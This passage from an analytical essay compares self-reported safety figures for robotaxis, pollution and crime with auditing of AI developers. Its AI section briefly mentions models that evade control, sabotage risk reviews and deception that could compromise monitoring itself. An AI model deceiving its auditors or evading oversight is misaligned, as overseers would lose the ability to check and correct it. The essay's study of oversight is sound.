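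The federal reports suggest the real effect is smaller. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported 950 driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments from January to September 2026, all counted under the 30-second rule. In early 2026 its customers were driving more than 20 million miles a day on FSD (Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026)). At that pace, the rate is one crash per 5.7 million miles, no worse than Tesla's own figure. Tesla supplied both numbers, so this checks only whether its reporting is consistent, not whether it is honest. Still, the main problem with "9 times" seems to be the baseline, not the count of Tesla's crashes.

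A Tesla driver who uses FSD and pays attention probably crashes less often than one who drives manually, but none of these figures shows how often FSD would crash without the driver.

### One fleet, opposite verdicts

Suppose a hypothetical robotaxi fleet has driven 10 million miles on city streets and reported 50 crashes, eight of which set off the robotaxi's own airbags. The crash rates for human drivers are real or derived from real ones.

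| What the comparison counts | Fleet | Human drivers over 10 million miles | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes, against police-reported crashes nationwide | 50 | 33 | 50% worse |
| Own-airbag crashes, against city streets where Waymo operates | 8 | 11 | 25% better |
| Own-airbag crashes, against all US roads | 8 | About 5 | 60% worse |

The middle row is the one to use for this fleet. The first row is unfair to the fleet because robotaxi companies report scrapes that human drivers would not report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 60% of human drivers' property-damage crashes go unreported. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. The last row divides Tesla's US average by three to follow Reuters' correction, and it is unfair because that baseline includes highways, where there are fewer crashes per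 mile.

The first problem affects reports on Tesla's robotaxis. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covered the early results, from cars that had human safety monitors on board. Using an estimate of 800,000 miles driven, Fortune (2026) concluded that the cars crashed four times as often as humans by Tesla's own baseline for minor collisions, or eight times as often by a federal baseline of one crash per 500,000 miles. The federal baseline appears to count crashes rather than crashed cars. Most crashes involve more than one car, so there are about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles nationwide but 3.3 crashed cars. Crash counts for a single company's fleet count its crashed cars, so the second rate is the better match, and it reduces "eight times" to about five. Even then, Tesla's count includes minor scrapes, while the national rate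 covers only police-reported crashes.

By September 2026 Tesla had reported 43 robotaxi crashes, 24 of them in almost 2 million miles driven without a safety monitor, or about 12 per million miles. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, have together filed over 2,700 reports since 2021, which is around ten for every million of Waymo's driverless miles. The comparison is very rough, because the reports include Zoox's crashes and test drives and the reporting rules changed in 2025. But Waymo has a good record on injuries, so a dozen reports per million miles doesn't show that a fleet is dangerous.

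Tesla's own summary is no more informative. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs its AI software, said that the robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident and that the reported ones involved others hitting a stationary Tesla (Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). "Notable" is vague, and if it means a serious injury, human drivers with Austin's rate of such injuries would also have about a 94% chance of driving that far without one. If Elluswamy's description of the reported incidents is right, they were not trivial, because since June 2025 a company has had to report a crash in which another vehicle hits its stationary car only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000 or the crash meets one of the more serious criteria.

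### How well does Waymo's figure hold up?

Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious injuries, compared with 58 expected from its baseline. Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault. It takes the severity from police reports and leaves out crashes for which it couldn't get one, but if three of those had been serious, the reduction would still be 90%. The reduction for the broader injury figure is 82% with an adjustment for unreported human crashes and about 74% without it. The airbag figure also shows an 82% reduction and needs no such adjustment.

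Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving with a human baseline matched to its vehicle types, roads and locations. Waymo's summary of the paper reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. With almost five times the mileage, the figures are now 93% and 96%. Waymo published its human baselines before it had most of these results, so it had less room to choose a flattering one afterwards. However, peer reviewers check the reasoning but don't look for crashes that a company failed to report.

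Insurance claims are a more independent record, because the injured person or the owner of the damaged car makes the claim. A 2024 study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 3.8 million driverless miles by Waymo cars and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. When it compared Waymo only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, which answers the objection about older cars that weakens Tesla's comparison. The studies are good evidence because outsiders made the claims, but they aren't independent audits. Swiss Re worked with Waymo on them, and three of the first study's six authors have also co-written Waymo's own safety papers.

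There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers on city streets. The evidence is much weaker for freeways, where Waymo has driven little, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to measure deaths separately. David Zipper of MIT wrote in Bloomberg that "we don't yet know" whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human one, as Fortune (2026) reported. He is right about minor crashes, because so many of those involving human drivers go unrecorded.

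### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff had tried to play the full video, at times over a poor connection, but had not pointed out the dragging, which many people at the company already knew about. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only the footage up to the first stop and learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA.

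California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Those penalties were small for a company of its size. Losing the permits did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

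Cruise reported the crash, so a count of its crashes would have been correct. But it withheld the part that reflected worst on its software, and that part became known because more than one agency was asking about the crash.

### What the reports caught and missed

Mandatory reporting has revealed crashes that the public would otherwise not have linked to driver-assistance software. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, including four fatal ones that nobody had publicly connected to the software. Tesla also confirmed in a report that driver assistance was "engaged" when one of its cars crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). But NHTSA's definition of "engaged" includes software that was on up to 30 seconds earlier, and Tesla redacted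 the details, so readers can't judge whether the software was to blame.

The written accounts that Tesla does release sometimes include important details missing from the rest of its crash reports. Motorhead found five robotaxi crashes in which a remote human operator was driving, although Tesla had reported its automated system as engaged. In two of them, only the written account mentioned the operator. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter from two senators complaining that Tesla was the only company that routinely redacted crash details. Tesla no longer redacts all of them. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces an account from September of a robotaxi that hit a pothole in Dallas, after which a passenger reported seeking medical care.

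The reports also miss crashes that the company never hears about. This matters most for driver assistance, because the cars are privately owned. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Tesla could therefore look worse than a rival that learns about fewer of its crashes. The senators point out that a severe crash can also destroy the equipment that sends the data.

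Companies don't have to report dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating an allegation that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The allegation came from a member of the public who sent three video links (NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026)).

The most important omission is mileage, because crash rates can't be calculated without it. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to require companies to report mileage or to require independent verification of the reports. It argued that the reporting system exists to give early warning of defects, that verification would delay the reports, and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints. That is reasonable for finding defects, but it lets companies decide whether to disclose their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and could stop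 if its crash rate got worse.

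## When does auditing make self-reported figures accurate?

Whether NHTSA was right to put speed ahead of verification depends on how much verification improves the figures. Before-and-after comparisons rarely show how much, because agencies tend to bring in auditors during a scandal, when staff are already being more careful. The best evidence comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists and the pollution regulator changed the auditing rules for a randomly chosen half of the factories.

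### When the factory hires its auditor

Since 1996 Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and reports to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification over an inaccurate report. But each factory chose and paid its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that factories paid about $480 on average for an audit. Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly $800, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

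The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them $900 from a central fund, whatever they reported. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks received $1,050 an audit, and the least accurate quarter received $700.

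Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
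| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, 44% of readings were actually over the limit, and auditors reported about two thirds of those as compliant. This estimate assumes that they rarely reported compliant readings as over the limit. Under the new system, they reported about one in seven of the readings over the limit as compliant.

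Airborne particle readings in the old reports were also suspiciously concentrated just inside the limit. Auditors placed 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the re-checks placed only 19% there. Auditors who invented readings presumably chose narrow passes because these were less conspicuous than violations and more believable than spotless results. Under the reform, 39% of auditors' readings were still in that range, compared with 14% of re-checks, so some invention continued.

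In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules, which suggests that the reform did more than attract more honest auditors.

Factories under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

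The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the factories that cleaned up were the worst polluters, and most of them stayed over the limit. They cleaned up because an honest report put them at the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases when a factory was over the limit by a factor of ten, but in fewer than 10% when it was slightly over.

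Better auditors didn't solve every problem. Around 30% of the factories in each group filed no audit report, and the researchers found signs that especially dirty factories were avoiding audits. Auditors also scheduled their visits in advance under both systems, so a factory could run its filters properly just for that day. Two years may also be too short to show whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors they checked.

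Because the changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but faces no re-checks can keep the extra money without auditing more accurately. One who faces re-checks but needs the factory's business next year still benefits from a reputation for leniency. Weaker, non-randomised evidence supports two of the changes. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as the accuracy payments began. After the colleges re-checked one of a firm's clients under the old system, the firm's reports on factories under that system became more accurate.

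3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. It does not list accuracy payments among these reforms. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither factories nor officials can choose them, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the economists' research network.

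The national government adopted less of the design. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules in August 2025 that require random assignment but leave the fees to later guidelines. The rules also list audits done "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project) among auditors' duties, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear authority and poor transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. If companies negotiate the fees, auditors will again have a reason to please them or to skimp on the work.

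### Taking the readings out of officials' hands

China made it harder to submit false pollution figures. Local environmental bureaus used to collect readings from air-quality stations and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. Local officials' promotions depended partly on meeting targets, which had come to include cleaner air. Most of the cities with existing stations then switched to a system that sends readings to the central government in real time, with deadlines in January 2013 and January 2014.

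Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings from just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to a hundredth of a millimetre across, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre. The researchers describe this as a 35% rise because they measure it against the average after the switch, 99.5, but it is a rise of more than half from the roughly 65 that the stations would have been reporting before.

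Satellite measurements of haze show no jump at the switch, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. The bureaus also kept the same PM10 instruments, which had worked all along. The main change was that officials no longer handled the readings before the central government received them.

A daily average also now needed at least 20 hours of readings, up from 12. If the air contained 60 micrograms for half the day and 140 for the other half, the true average would be 100, but under the old rule a bureau could leave out the worse half and report 60. Some of the jump may therefore come from the stricter rule. But a bureau whose gaps were random would have reported about the same average under either rule, so the change matters mainly because it stopped officials from choosing which hours to count.

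Only some cities under-reported. Of the 74 cities that the researchers tested individually, 33 had a statistically significant jump, and in 12 of those it exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger jumps. Correcting every city's old figures by the national average would therefore have made honest cities look more polluted than they were, while leaving the worst under-reporters' figures too low. Cities could also switch before their deadline, so some may have chosen a season when the air was improving. That would hide part of the jump, so under-reporting could have been greater than the jumps suggest.

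Accurate figures seem to have changed what officials did. In *Informed Enforcement*, Axbard and Deng found that China's pollution monitors led to more and better-targeted enforcement against local polluters and reduced overall pollution. These effects came from officials with performance incentives. So the pressure that had once encouraged some officials to falsify readings could produce real improvements when falsifying them became difficult.

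Automatic monitors can still fail. Chinese media have reported that people sprayed water in front of one, though Greenstone and colleagues suspect that this was less common than ordinary misreporting. Operators can also turn a monitor off when it suits them, and *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* studies these strategic shutdowns. More fundamentally, automatic monitoring works only for things an instrument can measure, and no instrument can distinguish a burglary from a theft.

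### Starting from the victim's report

For crime, the closest equivalent to a sensor reading is the original report from the public, such as a phone call, because it exists before the police decide what to record. In 2014 Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), which inspects the police in England and Wales, examined over 8,000 such reports. For each, inspectors worked out whether the national rules required the police to record a crime, then checked whether they had.

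According to HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*, the police failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The Independent's *Police failing to record quarter of all sexual offences, says watchdog* put the share that went unrecorded at 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violent crime. Inspectors also found more than 200 rapes that the police had recorded and then wrongly cancelled.

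Public Sector Executive, a trade publication, describes one of the unrecorded crimes. Social services told a police force that a father had hit his seven-year-old son with a wooden spoon and bruised him. Social workers took steps to protect the boy, but the police recorded no crime. They should have recorded one, because the rules cover reports from anyone reasonably acting for the victim. An auditor who read only the force's crime records would not have found the case.

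These rates make a large difference to the totals. If the police record a share *r* of the crimes reported to them, then

crimes reported = crimes recorded ÷ *r*.

Because 19% of reported crimes are missing from police records, the number reported is 23% higher than the number recorded. For violent crime, it is 49% higher. A police force that went from recording 67% of reported violent crimes to 90% would announce a 34% rise even if violence stayed the same.

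A random sample of 8,000 would estimate the national rate to within about one percentage point. Split equally among the 43 forces, it would provide fewer than 190 reports each, with a margin of error of five to six points. That is precise enough to identify a terrible force, but not to rank most of them.

The inspection came after James Patrick, an officer in London's Metropolitan Police, alleged that massaging the figures was "common knowledge" in every force. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority ruled that police-recorded crime no longer met its standards, as The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog* reported. HMIC's findings support Patrick's view that the figures were too low, but they are less clear about why. HMIC stressed that it was inspecting the data, not the integrity of the police, and it rejected claims that officers were under pressure to manipulate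 figures. Yet in its survey of more than 17,000 police staff, 39% of those who made recording decisions reported performance and other pressures. Auditors who re-read a call can tell that a crime is missing from the count, but not whether the officer was careless, overworked or trying to meet a target.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General (2023) carried out a narrower check. Its auditors compared officers' written accounts with the offence codes in a sample of assault-related reports and found that the police had misclassified 3.1% of incidents. This figure is not comparable with the 33% of violent crimes missing in England and Wales, because it measures miscoded reports rather than missing crimes. The auditors stated that they did not try to verify the reports themselves. They could therefore catch an officer who described a stabbing and coded it as a minor assault, but not one who left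 the knife out of the description or never wrote a report.

An audit of an AI developer's harm figures would have the same problem if the auditors read only conversations that the classifier had flagged, because they would never see the cases it missed.

### An audit built to catch mistakes

New York's police audited their own crime figures extensively. The former federal prosecutors who reviewed the audits in 2013 called them "robust" and "professional", according to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013). They mainly criticised the audits for concentrating on "human error". *NYPD Downgrades Crimes Despite Its Best Efforts, Report Finds* (2013) quotes their conclusion that there were "few other procedures" to control an officer who wanted to manipulate the figures.

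When staff code a crime wrongly by mistake, they usually leave an accurate description next to the wrong code, so an auditor can notice the mismatch. But staff who want to hide a crime can refuse to take the report, or alter the paperwork before it goes into the computer, and the records then agree with one another and pass the audit. The department's low error rates were therefore better evidence that staff coded crimes carefully than that they reported them honestly.

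The reviewers also found that the annual crime totals did not account for errors among minor offences (Morganteen, 2013), where downgraded crimes end up. They applied the error rates in categories such as petty theft and lost property, and estimated that more than 2,000 grand larcenies could be missing from the 2009 total.

The same error rate can matter more in a large category than in a small one. Suppose a city records 20,000 serious thefts and 100,000 minor ones, and 2% of each belong in the other category. Auditors who check only the serious thefts will find 400 that were minor, and will conclude that the published total for serious thefts is slightly too high. If they also check the minor thefts, they will find 2,000 that were serious. The correct total is 21,600, so the published total is about 7% too low.

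The review was limited because the police commissioner appointed the reviewers, who had no subpoena power and relied on information from the department. Every officer they interviewed denied feeling pressure from superiors to manipulate reports. But John Eterno, whose survey of retired officers had helped to start the controversy, told Morganteen that the department had picked the four precincts where the interviews took place. Eterno has an interest in defending his survey, but the objection is reasonable. Serving officers interviewed in precincts picked by their employer would have much more to lose by admitting to pressure than retired officers answering a survey. The review's criticisms of the department are more convincing, because reviewers appointed by the commissioner had little reason to exaggerate them.

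An accurate audit can still come too late to correct figures before they are announced, as New York's more recent crime figures show. Gothamist's *Crime is mostly down in NYC but the NYPD's audited stats often* found that the falls in crime the police department announces at its quarterly press conferences often shrink, and sometimes reverse, after it audits the numbers. For example, the police commissioner, Jessica Tisch, credited a safety plan for a fall in crime on public transport in the first half of 2025, but the audited figures showed a rise of about 1.5%.

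This could happen without any manipulation. If last year's audited total was 1,000 and this year's unaudited total is 985, crime appears to be down 1.5%. If the audit then adds 3%, as it does every year, this year's total becomes about 1,015, and crime is up 1.5%. The department could avoid the problem by comparing the unaudited totals for both years, or by waiting for the audit. If it announces the early number, the more flattering figure gets most of the publicity.

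### Conditions for a working audit

The cases suggest five conditions, but the evidence for some of them is much stronger than for others.

| Condition | Main evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The audited organisation neither picks nor pays the auditor | Gujarat | Randomised experiment, but only as part of a package |
| Someone re-checks a random sample of the auditor's work | Gujarat | The same experiment, plus weaker evidence for re-checks alone |
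| The auditor can get at raw records | China, England and Wales, Chicago, New York | Before-and-after comparison across 123 Chinese cities; otherwise individual cases |
| The audited organisation does not control the definitions | Border Patrol assaults, veterans' waiting times | Individual cases |
| Inaccurate reporting has consequences | Gujarat's accuracy payments, New York | Non-randomised comparison; individual cases |

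Being a separate company is not enough to make an auditor independent. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors were certified, had term limits and could lose their licences, yet they hid most violations because their income came from the factories they audited. HMIC and the New York reviewers didn't depend on repeat business in the same way, so the Gujarat experiment is less relevant to them. Its results apply most directly where an organisation can choose its own auditor.

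Even infrequent random re-checks can be a serious threat to auditors who invent readings. If each visit has a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who invents the readings for ten visits has an 89% chance of having at least one of them re-checked. Re-checks also don't have to delay the figures, since Gujarat's colleges made their visits after the auditors. That weakens NHTSA's argument about delay, because a regulator could accept crash reports immediately and verify a random sample later.

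Audit reforms need not be expensive. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that theirs cost about $1,300 per factory, including the factories' spending on pollution control, and brought benefits of about $7,300 per factory. Those benefits came from cleaner air and water, so the ratio can't be applied to crime figures or chatbots.

Raw records are useful to an auditor only if the organisation hasn't already filtered them. China's central government had always received figures from the local bureaus, but the bureaus chose what to send. Chicago's auditors had accounts that the officers had written themselves. A log of emergency calls avoids this problem but has gaps, since some people report crimes in person and others don't report them at all.

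Giving auditors authority over definitions has the least systematic evidence behind it, but the reasoning is strong. An auditor who has to accept an organization's definitions can certify a misleading figure without making any mistake. An auditor who checked the Border Patrol's 126 assaults against the agency's own counting method would have found the multiplication correct. One who checked a veteran's waiting time against the "desired date" in the file could have found a wait of zero days and approved it.

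Police forces in England and Wales have less room to choose their own definitions, because they follow recording rules from the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing. HMIC's *Crime-recording* explains that inspectors examined how each force applied those rules, so a force could not justify a missing crime by citing its own definition. An auditor who cannot hold organisations to a common set of rules can at least recalculate the figure under a second definition and publish both results.

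Consequences can make reporting worse if the people reporting a figure are judged on the figure itself rather than its accuracy. In Gujarat, researchers rewarded auditors for matching the re-checks, while the regulator penalised factories for pollution, so the auditors had no reason to understate it. In New York, commanders had to answer for rises in crime, but the department had no way to track whether it had retrained the officers responsible for "egregious" recording errors, as it had promised. Washington's incentives were similarly mismatched after it closed its review unit.

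## Who checks AI developers' figures now?

As of December 2026, no check in force gives outsiders routine access to the records behind a deployment figure, such as OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. Outsiders see some other records, and developers occasionally agree to share usage data with an evaluator.

| Check | What outsiders see | Records behind a deployment figure? | Who chooses and pays the checker |
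|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety documents, reports of serious incidents | No | There is no auditor |
| EU code of practice | The model, before and after release | Nothing specific | The developer has to find an evaluator |
| Government institutes | Models before release, sometimes internal documents | No | The government pays, but the developer decides on access |
| Private evaluators | Usually what any customer sees | Occasionally, by agreement | The developer decides on access; donors or developers pay |

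New York's RAISE Act is missing from the table because it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) called it a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence. The law doesn't require audits. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, according to Lawfare, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

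ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to find out whether companies comply, and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex fits that description, since the complaint came from a watchdog group, not an inspector.

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, takes a more favorable view in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to carrying out the law. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have the power to verify what they claim. Both descriptions can be right, because officials may have the power to check a claim but no regular occasion to use it. The guide says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about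 serious incidents. The state also has to decide which companies the law covers and how detailed their frameworks must be. The guide's contributors know the system well but are not detached from it. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state's emergency services office, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

New York's law copies much of California's. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law doesn't require audits either, but it creates an office that can add reporting requirements without a new law.

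These laws' narrow definition of harm is a bigger obstacle to checking deployment figures. New York's law focuses on "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control. If a chatbot contributed to 1,000 suicides in separate conversations, those deaths would not meet that definition. California's law has a similar focus. A developer could therefore comply with both laws while publishing a badly wrong estimate of how many users are in crisis.

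The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026, but developers that sign and comply are presumed to meet the EU's AI Act. In a proposal that month, Brundage and colleagues judged that the code partly covers emotional dependence, self-harm and similar effects, which the California and New York laws leave out. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators, including after release, unless they can't find qualified ones. That exception could matter a lot because there are so few. Evaluators also can't learn how many suicidal users a released model has by testing how it answers one.

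### How far outsiders get

The British and American governments each have an institute that tests models, usually before release. The UK's AI Security Institute is the larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Some developers have shown the institutes internal documents and a model's written reasoning. But testing a model before release can't verify figures about its deployment, which hasn't happened yet. A critical forum post, *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, quotes the UK institute's own statement that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety".

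Private evaluators include METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models. They do a small share of the published work. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them internally. The same few outside groups appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate.

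Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators seldom get more than a few weeks, and sometimes only days. They have a fraction of the computing power and staff of the developer's own safety team, and most have the same access as a paying customer. Developers sometimes update the model halfway through a test, or switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy, without telling the evaluator. In January 2026, the dedicated non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time specialists between them.

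Independence is harder to fix than staffing. An evaluator that wants early access to next year's model needs the developer's goodwill, even if a foundation funds its work. AI evaluators can depend on developers for access much as the Gujarat auditors depended on factories for income. Many of the proposal's contributors work for evaluators that want more access, so they have an interest in this complaint, but they also know the contracts first-hand.

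Anthropic has shared data with METR, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have shared data with Transluce. These are good precedents, but a developer can choose which records to share, and nothing obliges it to share data again if the results are worse.

Outsiders have less to check on environmental and social effects, because an auditor can verify an energy figure only if someone has published it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources. It found that the developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial and, on environmental impact, declining.

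### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work inside the companies, with access to confidential material. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much an audit can establish. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one model, its reasoning, some internal documents, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
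| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, decision records, past incidents, staff across the company | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; millions of dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, including the models' internal workings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; millions of dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

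At the first level, the auditor mostly relies on what the company says. At the second, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and interviews staff about how they made decisions. A second-level audit should expose a developer that published only its favourable results, and would probably also have shown why GPT-5.1 Instant's self-harm score fell.

Neither of the lower levels of assurance is designed to catch a company that sets out to deceive. New York's police audits had the same weakness. For the highest levels, Brundage and colleagues suggest drawing random samples of logs, comparing public documents with private ones and paying whistleblowers.

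The proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the leading ones. Level 2 is affordable, since a law requiring it of companies with revenue above $500 million would cost the smallest of them about 0.2% of their revenue. Levels 3 and 4 aren't technically feasible yet. The proposal's guess was that they might be by early and late 2027, respectively, if investment began quickly.

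Brundage and colleagues conclude that frontier AI auditing, as they define the term, "does not yet exist". The best work so far reached level 1, and METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models was among the first to do so. METR has since seen more of Anthropic's data, but most assessments still examine a model at a single point in time. Such an assessment can mislead even if all its findings are correct, because the developer might loosen a filter or replace a classifier a month after an auditor approves its chatbot. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit results to expire automatically when something important changes.

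Under the proposal, auditors would verify companies' claims about self-harm and emotional dependence. But its summary of typical level 2 access lists training logs, test logs and incident records, not users' conversations. Auditors would have clear authority to examine any system, including the one that produced the 0.15% figure, only at level 3. Auditing a single deployment figure would therefore require deeper access than level 2 usually provides, though to a much smaller part of the company.

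### What companies do with outside findings

Access is of limited use if nobody acts on what evaluators find. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Harvard researchers tested whether evaluators' findings lead to action. They collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings that described a problem with an identifiable model or developer and that could, by the developers' own frameworks, indicate a real safety hazard.

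Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if the company documented a particular fix, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and credited the finding. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 findings had influenced policy, but only one led to binding action.

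This is strong evidence that the public can't tell what companies do about outside findings, but much weaker evidence that companies ignore them. A developer that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced the fix without saying who had found the flaw, counts as not having responded. Security teams often have good reasons to keep a fix quiet, at least for a while. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings counted as having no response, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%, and the study's figure would still be 14%.

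If developers had to answer each serious finding within a set time, even confidentially to a regulator, the regulator or others who saw the answers could tell quiet fixes from ignored warnings. The Belfer Center study recommends formal duties of this kind, borrowed from industries such as food, drugs and transport. Its first author, Stephen Casper, also contributed to the proposal for frontier AI auditing, so the two aren't independent endorsements of the idea.

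### Audits that lawmakers have planned

Illinois will be the first US state to require audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes under the Act, and must assess the company's internal controls and sign the result. The law firm Cooley's comparison, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), treats this as a shift from disclosure to verification and notes that the EU already requires independent audits of very large online platforms.

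The developer, however, chooses and pays the auditor. The Act forbids making the fee depend on the result and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. These rules don't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year, and they may not stop the auditor from selling the developer other services. Enron, the energy company destroyed by its accounting fraud in 2001, was paying its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The Act's audit rules also don't provide for anyone to re-check a sample of the auditor's work, as colleges did in Gujarat.

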